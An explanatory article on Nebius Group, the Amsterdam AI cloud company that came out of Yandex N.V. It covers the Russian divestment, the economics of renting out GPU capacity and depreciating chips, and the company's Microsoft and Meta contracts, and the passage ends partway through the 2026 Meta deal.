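# Nebius: its rise as an AI cloud company and the market's reaction to its 2026 Meta deal

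## How Nebius grew out of Yandex

Nebius Group is an Amsterdam company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). On 16 March 2026 it announced a five-year contract worth up to $27 billion with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Nebius shares rose 14% before the stock exchange opened, according to The Next Web's *Meta commits up to $27 billion to Nebius* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius five days before the Meta announcement. Twenty months earlier, Nebius was still called Yandex N.V. and was completing the sale of Russia's best-known search engine, the business that had made it famous.

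### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

A cloud company rents out its servers over the internet, so customers can use computers without buying them. Most cloud servers run websites, databases and office software on ordinary processors. AI work depends on a different chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), which carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Developers use GPUs to train AI models and to run the finished models. Nvidia makes most of these chips.

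Nebius is a neocloud, a cloud company built mainly to rent out AI chips, rather than a general-purpose cloud provider. Its *Form 20-F* (2025), the annual report to the US securities regulator for 2024, lists CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda Labs as its primary competitors. At that point, Nebius' customers were mostly AI start-ups and independent developers, who could rent anything from a single GPU to a cluster of many thousands.

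Hyperscalers are the largest technology companies that run their own global data centres, such as Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google. In the same report, from April 2025, Nebius also listed Microsoft, Amazon and Google among its competitors. Five months later, Microsoft signed a contract to rent at least $17.4 billion of capacity from Nebius.

Technology companies with their own data centres probably rent from others because it is faster than building more. They are unlikely to be short of money, since The Next Web put the major companies' expected spending on data centres and AI equipment at about $650 billion for 2026, including up to $135 billion by Meta. But an AI data centre needs land, a large supply of electricity, a building and chips, and even a very rich company has to wait for each of them. A neocloud that has already secured a site and its power can provide working machines sooner.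 Nebius signed the agreement for a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, in February 2025 and hoped to have the first machines running there that summer.

Renting also shifts some of the risk to the neocloud, which raises the money and buys the chips. The hyperscaler pays over the life of the contract and can leave at the end if it needs less computing or wants newer hardware. In exchange, the hyperscaler pays the neocloud's profit margin on top of the cost and relies on a much smaller company to deliver on time.

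### A Dutch parent with a Russian business

Arkady Volozh, the founder and chief executive of Nebius, comes from Guryev (now Atyrau) in Soviet Kazakhstan. He studied applied mathematics in Moscow and started a small business importing personal computers from Austria. In 1989 he co-founded CompTek, which grew into one of Russia's largest distributors of network equipment, and began working on search technology. In 1993 he and Ilya Segalovich developed a search engine that could handle the many endings of Russian words. Volozh co-founded Yandex in 1997 and became its chief executive in 2000. Under him the company expanded from search into maps, taxis, online shopping, food delivery, self-driving cars and cloud computing.

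Yandex N.V., a Dutch company dating from 2004, became the parent of the Russian internet group Yandex in 2007. It listed its shares on Nasdaq in May 2011, raising $1.3 billion and giving foreign investors a way to buy into the Russian business. In November 2021 its market value was about $30 billion.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and within days Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares. The suspension lasted two years and eight months. In June 2022 the company bought back more than 90% of its convertible notes (bonds that holders can exchange for shares on set terms) for 70% of their face value in cash plus a fixed number of shares. In September it traded its news service and its content feed, Zen, to the Russian internet company VK for a food delivery business, which left entertainment streaming as its only media business.

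The European Union sanctioned Volozh in June 2022, and he resigned from all his positions at Yandex. The EU described him as a leading businessman in a sector that provided substantial revenue to the Russian government. It also cited the Russian state banks among Yandex's shareholders, the state's veto over sales of important intellectual property, and allegations that the search engine promoted state narratives. Yandex replied that it had to follow Russia's censorship laws. The economist Anders Åslund called the EU's reasons "poor and dubious". Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom sanctioned Volozh.

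Volozh had lived in Israel since 2014, but he made no public statement against the war in Ukraine for almost a year and a half. In August 2023 he declared himself "totally against Russia's barbaric invasion of Ukraine" and accepted a share of responsibility for his country's actions. He later said he had waited because he first needed to move about 1,000 employees out of Russia. The EU decided in February 2024 not to renew its sanctions against him and took him off its list in March. He could hardly have led an Amsterdam company that needed Western investors while under EU sanctions. By July 2024 he was running what remained of Yandex N.V. He gave up his Russian citizenship in February 2026.

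### What the buyers paid

Yandex N.V. (2024) announced on 5 February 2024 that it had agreed to sell all of the group's businesses in Russia, and some in other markets, for 475 billion roubles. The buyers were to pay at least half in cash and the rest in the company's own shares. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Western sanctions had in effect forced the split. The Russian government had to approve any such sale by a foreign owner and demanded a discount of at least 50% to "fair value". Yandex N.V. put that value at 918 billion roubles, or $10.2 billion, so the agreed price was roughly half.

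The buyers were a group of up to 50 Yandex managers, the oil company Lukoil, and companies owned by the investor Alexander Chachava and others, according to Value the Markets' *Tech company Yandex is selling Russian operations for $5 billion*. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov welcomed the deal and stressed that the Russian management would remain the main owner.

The Next Web put the sale price at about $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *Russia's Yandex reports record annual revenues for 2024* (2025) put it at $5.4 billion and called the sale the largest corporate exit from Russia since the invasion. The accounts in Nebius's annual report explain most of the difference by breaking the payment down by date and type.

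| | Cash ($ million) | Shares handed back (million) | Value of those shares ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First closing, 17 May 2024 | 2,458.1 | 67.6 | 931.1 | 3,389.2 |
| Second closing, 12 July 2024 | 184.2 | 94.9 | 1,355.3 | 1,539.5 |
| Total | 2,642.3 | 162.5 | 2,286.4 | 4,928.7 |

Yandex N.V. received about $4.9 billion in total for its Russia-based businesses, of which $2.6 billion was cash and $2.3 billion was shares. The Next Web's figure of $2.4 billion matches the first cash payment, received in Chinese yuan on 16 May 2024, and leaves out the remaining cash and the shares. The $5.4 billion figure is the valuation the two sides agreed on, which was "subject to adjustments", according to Yandex N.V.'s *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* (2024).

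That announcement also contained a third number, $2.8 billion, for the cash alone. The gap probably comes from the company's sale of 4% of the Russian business for $208 million just before the first closing. The buyer was a subsidiary that was itself part of the larger sale, and the stake was meant to provide shares for staff there. Adding this to the $2.64 billion gives $2.85 billion. The percentages also fit, since the buyers took 68% of the business in May and about 28% in July, leaving about 4%.

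The part of the payment made in Nebius's own shares brought in no money, but it left fewer shares with a claim on the company's remaining assets. The number of shares held by others fell from 361.5 million to 199.0 million, so a shareholder with 1% of the old company now had about 1.8% of the new one. Nebius recorded the returned shares at an average of about $14 each, a less certain figure than the cash amount because Nasdaq had not traded the shares for more than two years. The company kept the shares in its treasury so that it could give them to employees or sell them later, and before the end of the year it sold a fifth of them for well over $14 each.

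### What the company kept

The Dutch company sold Russian businesses that had revenue of $9.3 billion in 2023 and kept businesses that had $20.9 million. Yandex kept growing in Russia under its new owners, and its revenue passed one trillion roubles for the first time in 2024. The Dutch company, which became Nebius Group in August 2024, was left with about 1,300 employees, one large data centre, a great deal of cash and several young, largely unrelated businesses.

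The data centre stands in Mäntsälä, in southern Finland. Yandex had signed the agreement for the site in 2015, and the company owned the land and the building. In an overview of the new group, Nebius (2024) described the supercomputer there as the most powerful in Europe that customers could rent and one of the top 20 in the world. The company had already begun to extend the site. The data centre was probably the most useful thing for an AI cloud to inherit, because it came with power, cooling and a working team. The company had installed its first GPUs for the cloud business in late 2023, while it was still negotiating the sale of its Russian business.

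The engineers came next in importance. They had spent over a decade designing data centres, servers and racks for Yandex, and Nebius continued to design its own. Its servers can run in air of up to 40°C, so it can cool them with outside air instead of refrigeration. In its internal tests they used about 20% less power than comparable machines from other makers. In 2024 it also claimed that owning and running a GPU cost it 20 to 25% less than it cost an average provider. All these figures are the company's own. The number of engineers is also uncertain. The July 2024 overview listed more than 1,000 "top-tier AI engineers", but the annual report shows only 784 people in product development across the whole group at the end of 2023, and by December 2024 the company put the number for the AI cloud at around 400.

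Nebius also started with about $2.5 billion and no debt, because the buyers of the Russian business had taken over nearly all of the group's borrowings. The money allowed it to start ordering chips and leasing space at once. Its spending on equipment and other long-lived assets rose from $83 million in 2023 to $808 million in 2024. It signed for data-centre space in Paris in July 2024, in Kansas City in November and in Iceland in December.

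Nebius could not simply carry over its software. In July 2024 it was still replacing what it called "legacy IP" with a new cloud platform, which it launched that October. Its engineers' experience let it build the platform quickly, but customers were renting a new and little-tested product.

The rest of the inheritance lay outside the cloud:

- Avride develops self-driving cars and delivery robots. Its team of about 270 came out of Yandex's self-driving project, and it has since worked with Uber and Hyundai. Nebius warned in 2025 that it needed a lot of outside capital and might be sold or closed without it.
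- Toloka supplies data that people have written or checked for training AI models. Its customers include Amazon, Microsoft and the AI company Anthropic. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, led an investment in it in May 2025.
- TripleTen runs online courses for people who want to move into technology jobs, mainly in the United States and Latin America. More than 14,000 students enrolled in 2024.
- ClickHouse makes a fast open-source database. It began as an internal Yandex project and became a separate company in September 2021, and Nebius kept 28% of it.

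These businesses did little to get the AI cloud started, except as customers. Nebius's cloud business reported revenue of $9.6 million in 2023, but the group subtracted $8.0 million that year for sales between its own businesses, including their use of the cloud. Most of the cloud's early revenue therefore probably came from its sister companies. The ClickHouse stake was worth far more than the $89.7 million cost at which Nebius carried it in its books. In January 2026 investors valued ClickHouse at $15 billion. A 28% stake would be worth $4.2 billion at that price, although Nebius's share may have been smaller by then, since new funding rounds usually dilute existing owners. Nebius could sell such a holding to pay for data centres.

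### Did Yandex's past bring early access to chips?

According to The Next Web, Nebius gets Nvidia's newest hardware early partly because Yandex used to be one of Nvidia's largest customers outside the United States and China. The article gave no purchase figures and cited no source for the claim.

Nebius had made a milder version of the claim in its 2024 overview. It attributed its "preferential access to the latest and most powerful GPUs" to a long relationship with Nvidia, both as a cloud partner and as a company that builds its own servers around Nvidia's chips. It added that it would be among the first to offer Blackwell, then Nvidia's next generation of chips.

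By the end of March 2025, Nebius had about 30,000 GPUs, most of them Nvidia H200s, and planned to receive more than 22,000 Blackwell chips starting that year. Nvidia had also given it a status granted to cloud companies whose systems meet Nvidia's technical standard. Nebius said only a handful of companies worldwide had reached that status.

But Nvidia would welcome a customer with $2.5 billion in the bank and no debt whatever its history, so the deliveries don't show whether any goodwill from earlier purchases helped. Those purchases were also mostly for a business that Nebius no longer owns. Nebius warned investors in its annual report that it might not get hardware on time or on acceptable terms, but companies include such warnings in every annual report, so this one is little evidence either way.

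The working relationship with Nvidia looks genuine, and the engineers' experience of building servers around its chips must have helped. But it is unproven that Yandex's old orders put Nebius ahead of its rivals. Evidence for that would have to come from the size of those orders, or from delivery dates showing that Nebius got the same chips before CoreWeave or Lambda did. The cash and the Finnish site are a safer explanation for the quick start.

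### The first outside money

Nebius shares resumed trading on Nasdaq on 21 October 2024, under the symbol NBIS. Investors could sell there for the first time since February 2022, and the company had been worried about what would happen when they did. In July it had promised to return "a substantial proportion" of the sale proceeds to shareholders. In August shareholders authorised it to buy back up to 81 million shares at no more than $10.50 each. That limit represented the cash per share left after the sale, net of tax and costs, and included nothing for the value of the businesses.

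The buyback never took place. On 2 December 2024 Nebius announced that it would instead sell 33.3 million shares at $21.00 each, for a total of $700 million, in a private placement, a sale to a small group of chosen investors rather than to the public. The buyers included the venture capital firm Accel, funds managed by Orbis Investments, and Nvidia. The price was about 3% above the shares' average trading price since October. John Boynton, the chairman, argued that shareholders who wanted to leave had already had the chance to sell for more than $10.50, and that the money would do more good in the AI business.

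A full buyback would have cost about $850 million. By dropping it and raising $700 million, Nebius had up to $1.55 billion more to spend on chips and data centres than under the original plan.

When the deal closed on 12 December, Nebius confirmed that the shares for the placement came from its treasury. They were part of the stock that the Russian buyers had handed back as payment in the summer, so the placement turned part of the sale price into cash. It also diluted existing shareholders, as the new investors now owned 14% of the company. Volozh remained in control. In March 2025 he held about 13% of the shares but 55% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

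Nvidia took only a small part in the placement, ending up with about 0.5% of Nebius, worth roughly $25 million at $21 a share. Nebius already had billions in the bank, so the money mattered less than showing other investors and possible customers that the main supplier of AI chips was willing to publicly back a company that had until recently been Yandex. Volozh wrote to shareholders that the placement had brought "validation" as well as capital. Accel got the right to send one of its partners, Matt Weigand, to board meetings as an observer.

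At $21 a share, the company was worth about $4.25 billion before the new money came in. By the board's measure, about half of this was cash, although Nebius had already spent some of it by December. This suggests that investors valued the AI cloud, the three smaller businesses and the ClickHouse stake at somewhat over $2 billion in total.

### Revenue before the large contracts

Those businesses were still tiny in 2024, and the AI cloud made up only a little over half of their sales.

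| Revenue ($ million) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud | 0.5 | 9.6 | 68.3 |
| Toloka | 10.5 | 11.1 | 26.4 |
| TripleTen | 2.2 | 8.2 | 28.8 |
| Avride | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Sales within the group | 0.0 | −8.0 | −6.3 |
| Total | 13.5 | 20.9 | 117.5 |

The cloud business grew about sevenfold in 2024 as Nebius installed more GPUs and won more customers. The group lost $393.5 million on its continuing businesses that year, and two customers accounted for 38% of its revenue.

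When Nebius announced the placement, it forecast annualised run-rate revenue (ARR) of $750 million to $1 billion by the end of 2025. ARR is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so at the end of a year, a fast-growing company's ARR is well above its actual revenue for that year. Nebius's actual revenue in 2025 was $529.8 million, up 479%, according to the company's unaudited results, published in StorageNewsletter's *Nebius* (2026).

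That growth rate implies revenue of only $91.5 million for 2024, $26 million less than the figure in the annual report. Toloka had sales of $26.4 million that year, so Nebius most likely stopped counting Toloka as part of the group and removed its sales from the 2024 figure too.

If Meta buys the full $27 billion of capacity under its contract, it will pay Nebius an average of $5.4 billion a year, about ten times the whole group's 2025 revenue.

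## How renting out AI computing makes or loses money

Nebius has to build a data centre and fill it with chips before a contract such as Meta's brings in any revenue. Based on its 2026 figures, this costs about $40 million per megawatt of computing. Most of the money goes on chips, which newer ones may make obsolete within a few years. Nebius makes a profit only if the rent covers both this spending and the site's running costs while customers still want the chips.

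Neoclouds measure capacity in megawatts because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, so one megawatt runs about 500 chips. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### Power and sites

Nebius starts by securing electricity and land. According to the investor blog deepdivex, in *持仓整理 |Nebius Group (NBIS) Q3 财报解析*, this step takes about 1% of capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lived assets. The building takes 18 to 20%, and the GPUs take the remaining 80% or so. Because the first step costs little, Nebius can reserve far more power than it will soon use. Its announcements about power therefore refer to three different stages.

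| Stage | Meaning | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted power | Nebius has an agreement for the electricity | 4 GW in November 2026; target of 5 GW by the end of the year |
| Connected power | The data centre is complete and has electricity | Target of 0.8 to 1 GW by the end of 2026 |
| Active power | The machines are running for customers | About 0.33 GW on average in the third quarter of 2026 (estimate) |

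The contracted figure comes from ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд и безубыточность* (2026), a Russian report on Nebius's third-quarter results. Nebius had revenue of $980.8 million that quarter, or $3.9 billion at a yearly rate. Dividing the yearly rate by the average revenue from its 2026 capacity, about $12 million per megawatt, gives the estimate of active power. Actual active power is probably a little lower, since some of the revenue came from software and the group's other businesses.

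The target for contracted power has grown much faster than the target for finished data centres. On its November 2025 earnings call, Nebius (2025) raised its end-of-2026 target for contracted power from 1 GW to 2.5 GW, and by August 2026 the target was 5 GW. The target for connected power was 0.8 to 1 GW on both the November and August calls. Nebius expects to bring almost all its contracted power online within about three and a half years, but at $40 million per megawatt, building 4 GW would cost $160 billion. Contracted power therefore measures how much Nebius could build if it found the money and the customers.

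The next step is to build or lease a data centre. Nebius owns its Finnish site and is building on its own land in Independence, Missouri. In May 2026 Nebius (2026) announced that it had secured land and up to 1.2 GW of power for a site it will own in Pennsylvania. It leases its space in Paris, Kansas City and Iceland, and it leases the Vineland data centre from the developer DataOne. Leasing gives Nebius a building sooner and with less capital, but the rent includes the landlord's profit margin. Nebius's chief financial officer, Dado Alonso, expects new capacity in the company's own buildings to start improving profit margins in the second half of 2027.

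Vineland also shows how a local dispute can delay a leased site. DataOne decided to power the project with fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity on site without burning fuel, and this change required approval of a new site layout. A public hearing on the layout had adjourned without a vote by the time of Nebius's second-quarter earnings call in August, according to Zhitongcaijing's *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call* (2026), a machine-translated transcript. Tom Blackwell, the company's communications chief, said on the call that the fuel cells were quiet, that their emissions were very low and that the layout met every law. He expected quick approval once the public had been heard. In November Nebius pushed back the later phases of Vineland, along with some other leased capacity, to the first half of 2027.

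Most Nebius contracts let the company choose which site in a region to serve a customer from, so a delay at one data centre doesn't necessarily break a contract. To guard against such delays, Nebius also reserves more sites than it needs. But it can move a customer only if another site has finished machines to spare, and the company has said it sells all its capacity as fast as it can bring it online.

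A finished building with power earns nothing until Nebius's engineers have tested it, installed the network, joined the chips into clusters and loaded the company's cloud platform. Andrey Korolenko, who runs the company's infrastructure, said this work takes a few months and can take longer when Nebius is switching to a new generation of chips. He expected the power connected by the end of 2026 to come into use gradually during the first half of 2027. If a megawatt will earn $22.5 million a year, Nebius loses about $1.9 million in revenue for each month it waits.

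Electricity is scarce, but it is a minor expense compared with the chips. The deepdivex blog puts Nebius's power usage effectiveness at about 1.13, which means that each megawatt for the computers takes another 0.13 megawatts for cooling and other equipment. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run a megawatt of computing for a year costs about $0.7 million, or around 3% of what Nebius charges for that computing under its recent contracts.

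### Large clusters and the AI cloud

Nebius sells its capacity in two main ways. It builds large dedicated clusters for hyperscalers, which rent them for years at a time, and it runs its own AI cloud, where many customers share the same data centres.

A hyperscaler has its own software and engineers, so it mostly needs working machines in a powered building. Nebius can't add much to that, and it can't raise the price during the contract. In return, it gets predictable income from a customer with excellent credit, and banks will lend against that income. In July 2026, Nebius borrowed $775 million against one such contract.

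AI cloud customers usually sign contracts for one to three years. Nebius closed four large cloud deals in the second quarter of 2026, worth an average of more than $1 billion each. The customers were the AI companies Reflection and Cohere, an unnamed American AI laboratory and an unnamed trading firm. The annual contract value per megawatt of capacity was $20 million to $25 million, and the customers agreed to pay part of it in advance.

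Nebius has also begun renting out clusters for three to six months to customers in a hurry, such as an AI company that needs to finish training a model before a release date. In August, Nebius was negotiating these deals at yearly rates of $40 million to $50 million per megawatt and had recently signed one. At a yearly rate of $45 million, a six-month rental brings in $22.5 million per megawatt, as much as a typical medium-term contract brings in over a year. Nebius earns more from the short rental only if it can rent the machines again for the other half of the year.

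| Type of sale | Revenue per megawatt per year | Approximate price per chip per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average across 2026 capacity | $12 million | $2.70 |
| One to three years, signed in the second quarter of 2026 | $20–25 million | $4.60–5.70 |
| Signed in the third quarter of 2026 | Above $25 million | Above $5.70 |
| Three to six months, under negotiation in August 2026 | $40–50 million | $9.10–11.40 |

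The hourly prices assume 500 chips per megawatt running all year. They are rougher estimates for the first row because Nebius's older capacity includes earlier chips that each draw less power.

The high prices applied to only a small part of the business when Nebius reported them. At $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year, a $1 billion contract takes up 40 to 50 megawatts if it lasts one year and 13 to 17 if it lasts three. The four deals therefore needed about 50 to 200 megawatts, while Nebius was aiming for 800 to 1,000 connected megawatts by the end of the year. Volozh said Nebius could have sold all its planned 2027 capacity on the same terms but chose not to. Nobody can check that claim because the sales didn't happen, but the third-quarter prices support his decision to wait.

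Nebius held its first capacity auction in the summer of 2026 to find out what customers would pay. Quartr's *Nebius (NBIS) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) reported that the price was 15% above the previous record for Blackwell chips and 20% above the prices Nebius was then discussing with other Blackwell customers. The company sold only a small part of its capacity this way, and small auctions tend to sell to the few most desperate buyers. The auction price is therefore better evidence that Nebius had been charging too little than of what a full gigawatt would sell for.

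Holding capacity back works while prices rise. If they fall, Nebius will be left with unrented chips it bought at the height of a shortage. A company that sells everything years ahead avoids that risk, but it would have missed the price rise from $12 million to $25 million per megawatt.

### What the software adds

The cloud platform lets Nebius divide a data centre among many customers and rent the machines to someone else when a contract ends. It also makes it practical to offer short rentals and single GPUs. Customers with small engineering teams can use a large cluster because Nebius handles much of the work of keeping thousands of chips running together. In the autumn of 2025, Nebius launched a version called Aether, with the security and controls that large companies expect.

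Token Factory, which Nebius introduced at the same time, lets developers use AI models without renting chips. They send text to a model and pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The service runs open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Nebius tries to offer each important new model on the day of its release. In the weeks before the August call, it added models including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Customers can also use the service to train an open model further on their own data.

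A customer who rents a GPU from Nebius pays the same whether it is busy or idle, so the customer gains from using it efficiently. When Nebius sells tokens through Token Factory instead, Nebius gets that gain, because producing more tokens per second gives it more to sell from the same hardware. It also takes the risk that customers send too few requests to keep the chips busy. Nebius brought the teams of two AI software companies, Eigen AI and Clarifai, into Token Factory to improve it.

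Nebius also bought Tavily, which lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) search the internet. The number of developers using Tavily rose from 1 million in February 2026 to more than 2.5 million by August. This growth is better evidence of interest than of income, since developers who sign up for a search tool don't necessarily pay much for it.

Nebius gave no separate figure for software revenue on the August call. It counts Token Factory within its AI business, which brought in $575 million in the second quarter, 98% of the group's revenue. Alonso partly credited Token Factory and the recent acquisitions for the growth in revenue and profit, and described their revenue as high-margin. But new data-centre capacity and busier machines, which she also credited, probably mattered more. The missing figure suggests that software is not yet a large business, since Nebius would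 have good reason to publish the number if it were.

The platform also makes possible what Nebius calls its asset-light model. A partner pays for, builds and operates a data centre, while Nebius supplies the software, finds the customers and earns a fee without buying chips. Volozh said in August that dozens of possible partners had enquired and that the model was still at a very early stage. If the model succeeds, it would be the clearest evidence that the software has value of its own, because partners could rent out the machines without Nebius.

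### The income and cost of one megawatt

Nebius said its second-quarter cloud deals would pay back their capital spending in 22 months. At $20 million to $25 million a year per megawatt, revenue over 22 months would be $37 million to $46 million. This implies that a megawatt costs roughly $40 million to build, of which about $32 million would go on chips if they make up 80% of the cost.

The payback period for the third quarter's deals was 19 months. At $25 million a year per megawatt, that again implies a building cost of about $40 million per megawatt, so the payback period seems to have shortened because prices rose, with little change in building costs. This figure also fits the company's forecasts. Nebius plans to add more than 1 GW a year from 2027, which would cost over $40 billion at this rate, and it expects capex of $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027.

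Nebius calculates payback from revenue, without subtracting staff, electricity, rent or interest, so the figure does not show when an investment has earned back its cost. ServerNews specified that the payback periods of 19 and 22 months apply to comparable contracts of one to three years. They do not cover the long contracts with hyperscalers.

Running costs used up about half of the AI business's revenue in the second quarter, when its adjusted EBITDA margin was 50%. Adjusted EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items. If a megawatt of existing capacity earned $12 million a year, it cost about $6 million a year to run, including its share of the cost of the company's engineers and sales staff.

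A new contract in the middle of the second-quarter range brings in $22.5 million per megawatt a year. If running costs stay at $6 million, Nebius keeps $16.5 million a year and recovers its $40 million in about 29 months. If running costs rise with prices and still take half the revenue, recovery takes 43 months. Steady running costs are the more realistic assumption, since a chip uses no more electricity when its rental price rises. Interest is an additional cost, and borrowing the whole $40 million at 6% would add $2.4 million in the first year.

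Nebius would need 29 months to recover its investment, so a three-year contract would cover all of it. After a two-year contract, Nebius would have kept $33 million and would need the remaining $7 million from the next customer. After a one-year contract, it would still need $23.5 million. The high price per megawatt is therefore safest with a long contract, but the highest-priced deals last only a few months.

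Existing capacity earns much less, but it also cost less to build. Nebius previously worked with a payback period of two to three years, which implies a building cost of $24 million to $36 million per megawatt at $12 million in annual revenue per megawatt. If building cost $30 million, the middle of that range, and running costs are $6 million a year, Nebius needs five years to recover the money. A long contract suits this capacity because it fixes the rent for most of that time.

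### How long a chip lasts in the accounts

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip instead of subtracting the full price from its profit at once. The share that falls in each year is called depreciation. The company chooses the number of years, within what its auditors will accept. Choosing a longer life lowers the yearly cost and raises reported profit, although the company has spent the same amount of money.

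The table shows the two examples above with lives of four, five and six years. Figures are in millions of dollars per megawatt per year, and profit is before interest and tax.

| Assumed life | Depreciation, new capacity ($40 million) | Profit at $22.5 million revenue | Depreciation, existing capacity ($30 million) | Profit at $12 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 10.0 | 6.5 | 7.5 | −1.5 |
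| Five years | 8.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Six years | 6.7 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The new contracts make a profit under every assumption. The existing capacity loses money over four years, breaks even over five and makes a small profit over six. The calculation slightly understates profitability because it assumes that the buildings wear out with the chips. Buildings make up almost a fifth of the cost and last for decades.

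Nebius used to write off its servers over four years, which was more cautious than CoreWeave's six. By November 2026 it was using five years in its main profit forecast, which was to break even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027. The extra year helps that forecast substantially by lowering annual depreciation. Nebius spent $15.4 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026. If 80% of that went on computing hardware, depreciation on the hardware will be about $3.1 billion a year over four years or $2.5 billion over five. That difference of about $600 million a year comes from only nine months of purchases, and spending in 2027 should be far higher.

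Companies that rent out chips like to emphasise adjusted EBITDA, which excludes depreciation. In the third quarter of 2025, Nebius had an adjusted EBITDA loss of $5.2 million but a net loss of $119.6 million. As 24/7 Wall St. noted, most of the gap was depreciation of $99 million, about two-thirds of that quarter's revenue. Because Nebius spends four-fifths of its capex on chips, a profit measure that excludes their cost is a poor guide to whether the company makes money.

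### Older chips and newer rivals

Sceptics argue that even five years is too long. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by writing off chips over longer and longer periods. He said Nvidia's chips follow a product cycle of only two to three years.

A chip can lose its value while it still works. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, will do more computing per megawatt than Blackwell. Customers who can do the same work on fewer new chips will rent old ones only at a discount, and the discount grows with each generation. Nebius expects to start installing Vera Rubin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, so its new machines will soon compete with its Blackwell ones.

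The shortage of power could shorten a chip's life further. Suppose a megawatt of old chips earns $12 million a year, and replacing them in the same building would cost about $32 million. If the new chips earned $22.5 million a year, the extra $10.5 million a year would pay for the replacement in about three years, even if the old chips still worked and covered their running costs. A neocloud with plenty of connected power would run both old and new chips, but one that is short of power may do better by retiring the old chips early. It would then have to write off their remaining book value.

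In 2026, however, Nebius's auction set a record rental price for Blackwell chips, even though the approach of their successor should have been making them cheaper. Customers were offering still more for short rentals. Customers also keep paying for older chips when they can't get enough new ones, and Nebius said it had rented out all its capacity in the second quarter, including its older H200 chips.

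This is good evidence that chips have not lost their value as fast as Burry feared. It is weaker evidence for a five-year life, because Nebius has only rented out GPUs on a large scale since 2024, and none of the chips it has bought for the AI cloud is four years old yet. The price of older chips also depends on the shortage, which Nebius, its rivals and the hyperscalers are all spending heavily to end.

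How far rents could fall before Nebius lost money depends on the contract. Over five years, a new megawatt has to bring in $70 million to cover $40 million in construction costs and $30 million in running costs. A two-year contract at $22.5 million a year brings in $45 million, leaving $25 million to earn over the last three years, or $8.3 million a year. The rent could therefore fall by 63% after the contract ended and Nebius would still recover its costs, before interest. If customers stopped wanting the chips after four years, the rent in years three and four would have to be at least $9.5 million a year.

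The existing capacity has no such cushion, because at $12 million a year it needs the full rent for all five years to break even. If Nebius had to find new customers halfway through, any large fall in rents would cause a loss. Long contracts with hyperscalers protect against this risk as long as the customers keep paying and Nebius keeps delivering.

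## What the Meta contract commits each side to

Nebius has three long-term contracts with hyperscalers, one with Microsoft and two with Meta. The March 2026 Meta contract has the largest total value, at $27 billion, but only $12 billion of that is a firm order. Meta has to buy the remaining capacity only if Nebius doesn't sell it to other customers. The Microsoft contract has the largest firm value of the three.

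### The two contracts from 2025

Nebius signed the Microsoft contract on 8 September 2025. According to *Commercial Agreement with Microsoft* (2025), Nebius's filing with the US securities regulator, Microsoft gets dedicated GPUs at the Vineland data centre for five years. Nebius was to install them in several stages during 2025 and 2026, so the payments, which total about $17.4 billion, run until 2031. Microsoft may also order more capacity or services, which would raise the total to about $19.4 billion.

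Microsoft owes the $17.4 billion only if Nebius delivers. If a tranche is late, Nebius has a grace period and can offer Microsoft machines at another site. If it has none to offer, Microsoft may cancel that tranche while the others continue. Nebius also owes damages for late delivery. Either company can end the whole contract if the other becomes insolvent or commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 60 days. The insolvency rule has an exception for Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while it restructures its debts. Microsoft could not leave solely because the Nebius subsidiary entered Chapter 11, and the contract could pass to a solvent owner, which should reassure anyone who lends against it.

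Nebius signed with Microsoft before it had all the money for the machines, so the two companies' obligations began only once Nebius confirmed to Microsoft that it had the financing. Nebius delivered the first tranche on time, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Nebius Group N.V. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*, so it evidently gave that confirmation. Most of the remaining tranches were due in the second half of 2026.

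Nebius (2025) announced its first contract with Meta on 11 November 2025, worth about $3 billion over five years. It was smaller than the 2026 contract and much quicker to deliver, as Nebius planned to install everything within three months. In a letter to shareholders quoted by TechInformed, Nebius said the contract's size was "limited to the amount of capacity that we had available". Nebius had delivered all of that capacity by early February 2026, about a month before Meta signed the larger contract, so Meta had at least seen it meet one deadline.

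| Contract | Firm value ($ billion) | Maximum value ($ billion) | Firm revenue per year ($ billion) | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025 | 17.4 | 19.4 | 3.5 | In tranches, planned for 2025 and 2026 |
| Meta, November 2025 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | Complete by early February 2026 |
| Meta, March 2026 | 12.0 | 27.0 | 2.4 | In tranches from early 2027 |
| Total | 32.4 | 49.4 | 6.5 | |

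The yearly figures divide each contract's firm value by five and apply once all its machines are running.

### The $12 billion of dedicated capacity

Nebius and Meta signed the new contract on Friday 13 March 2026 and announced it the following Monday. Under this framework agreement, Meta places separate five-year orders. According to Nebius's *Commercial Agreement with Meta* (2026), the orders for dedicated GPU clusters total $12 billion. They cover several locations and include storage and network connections. In its announcement, Nebius (2026) described the clusters as one of the first large installations of Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform.

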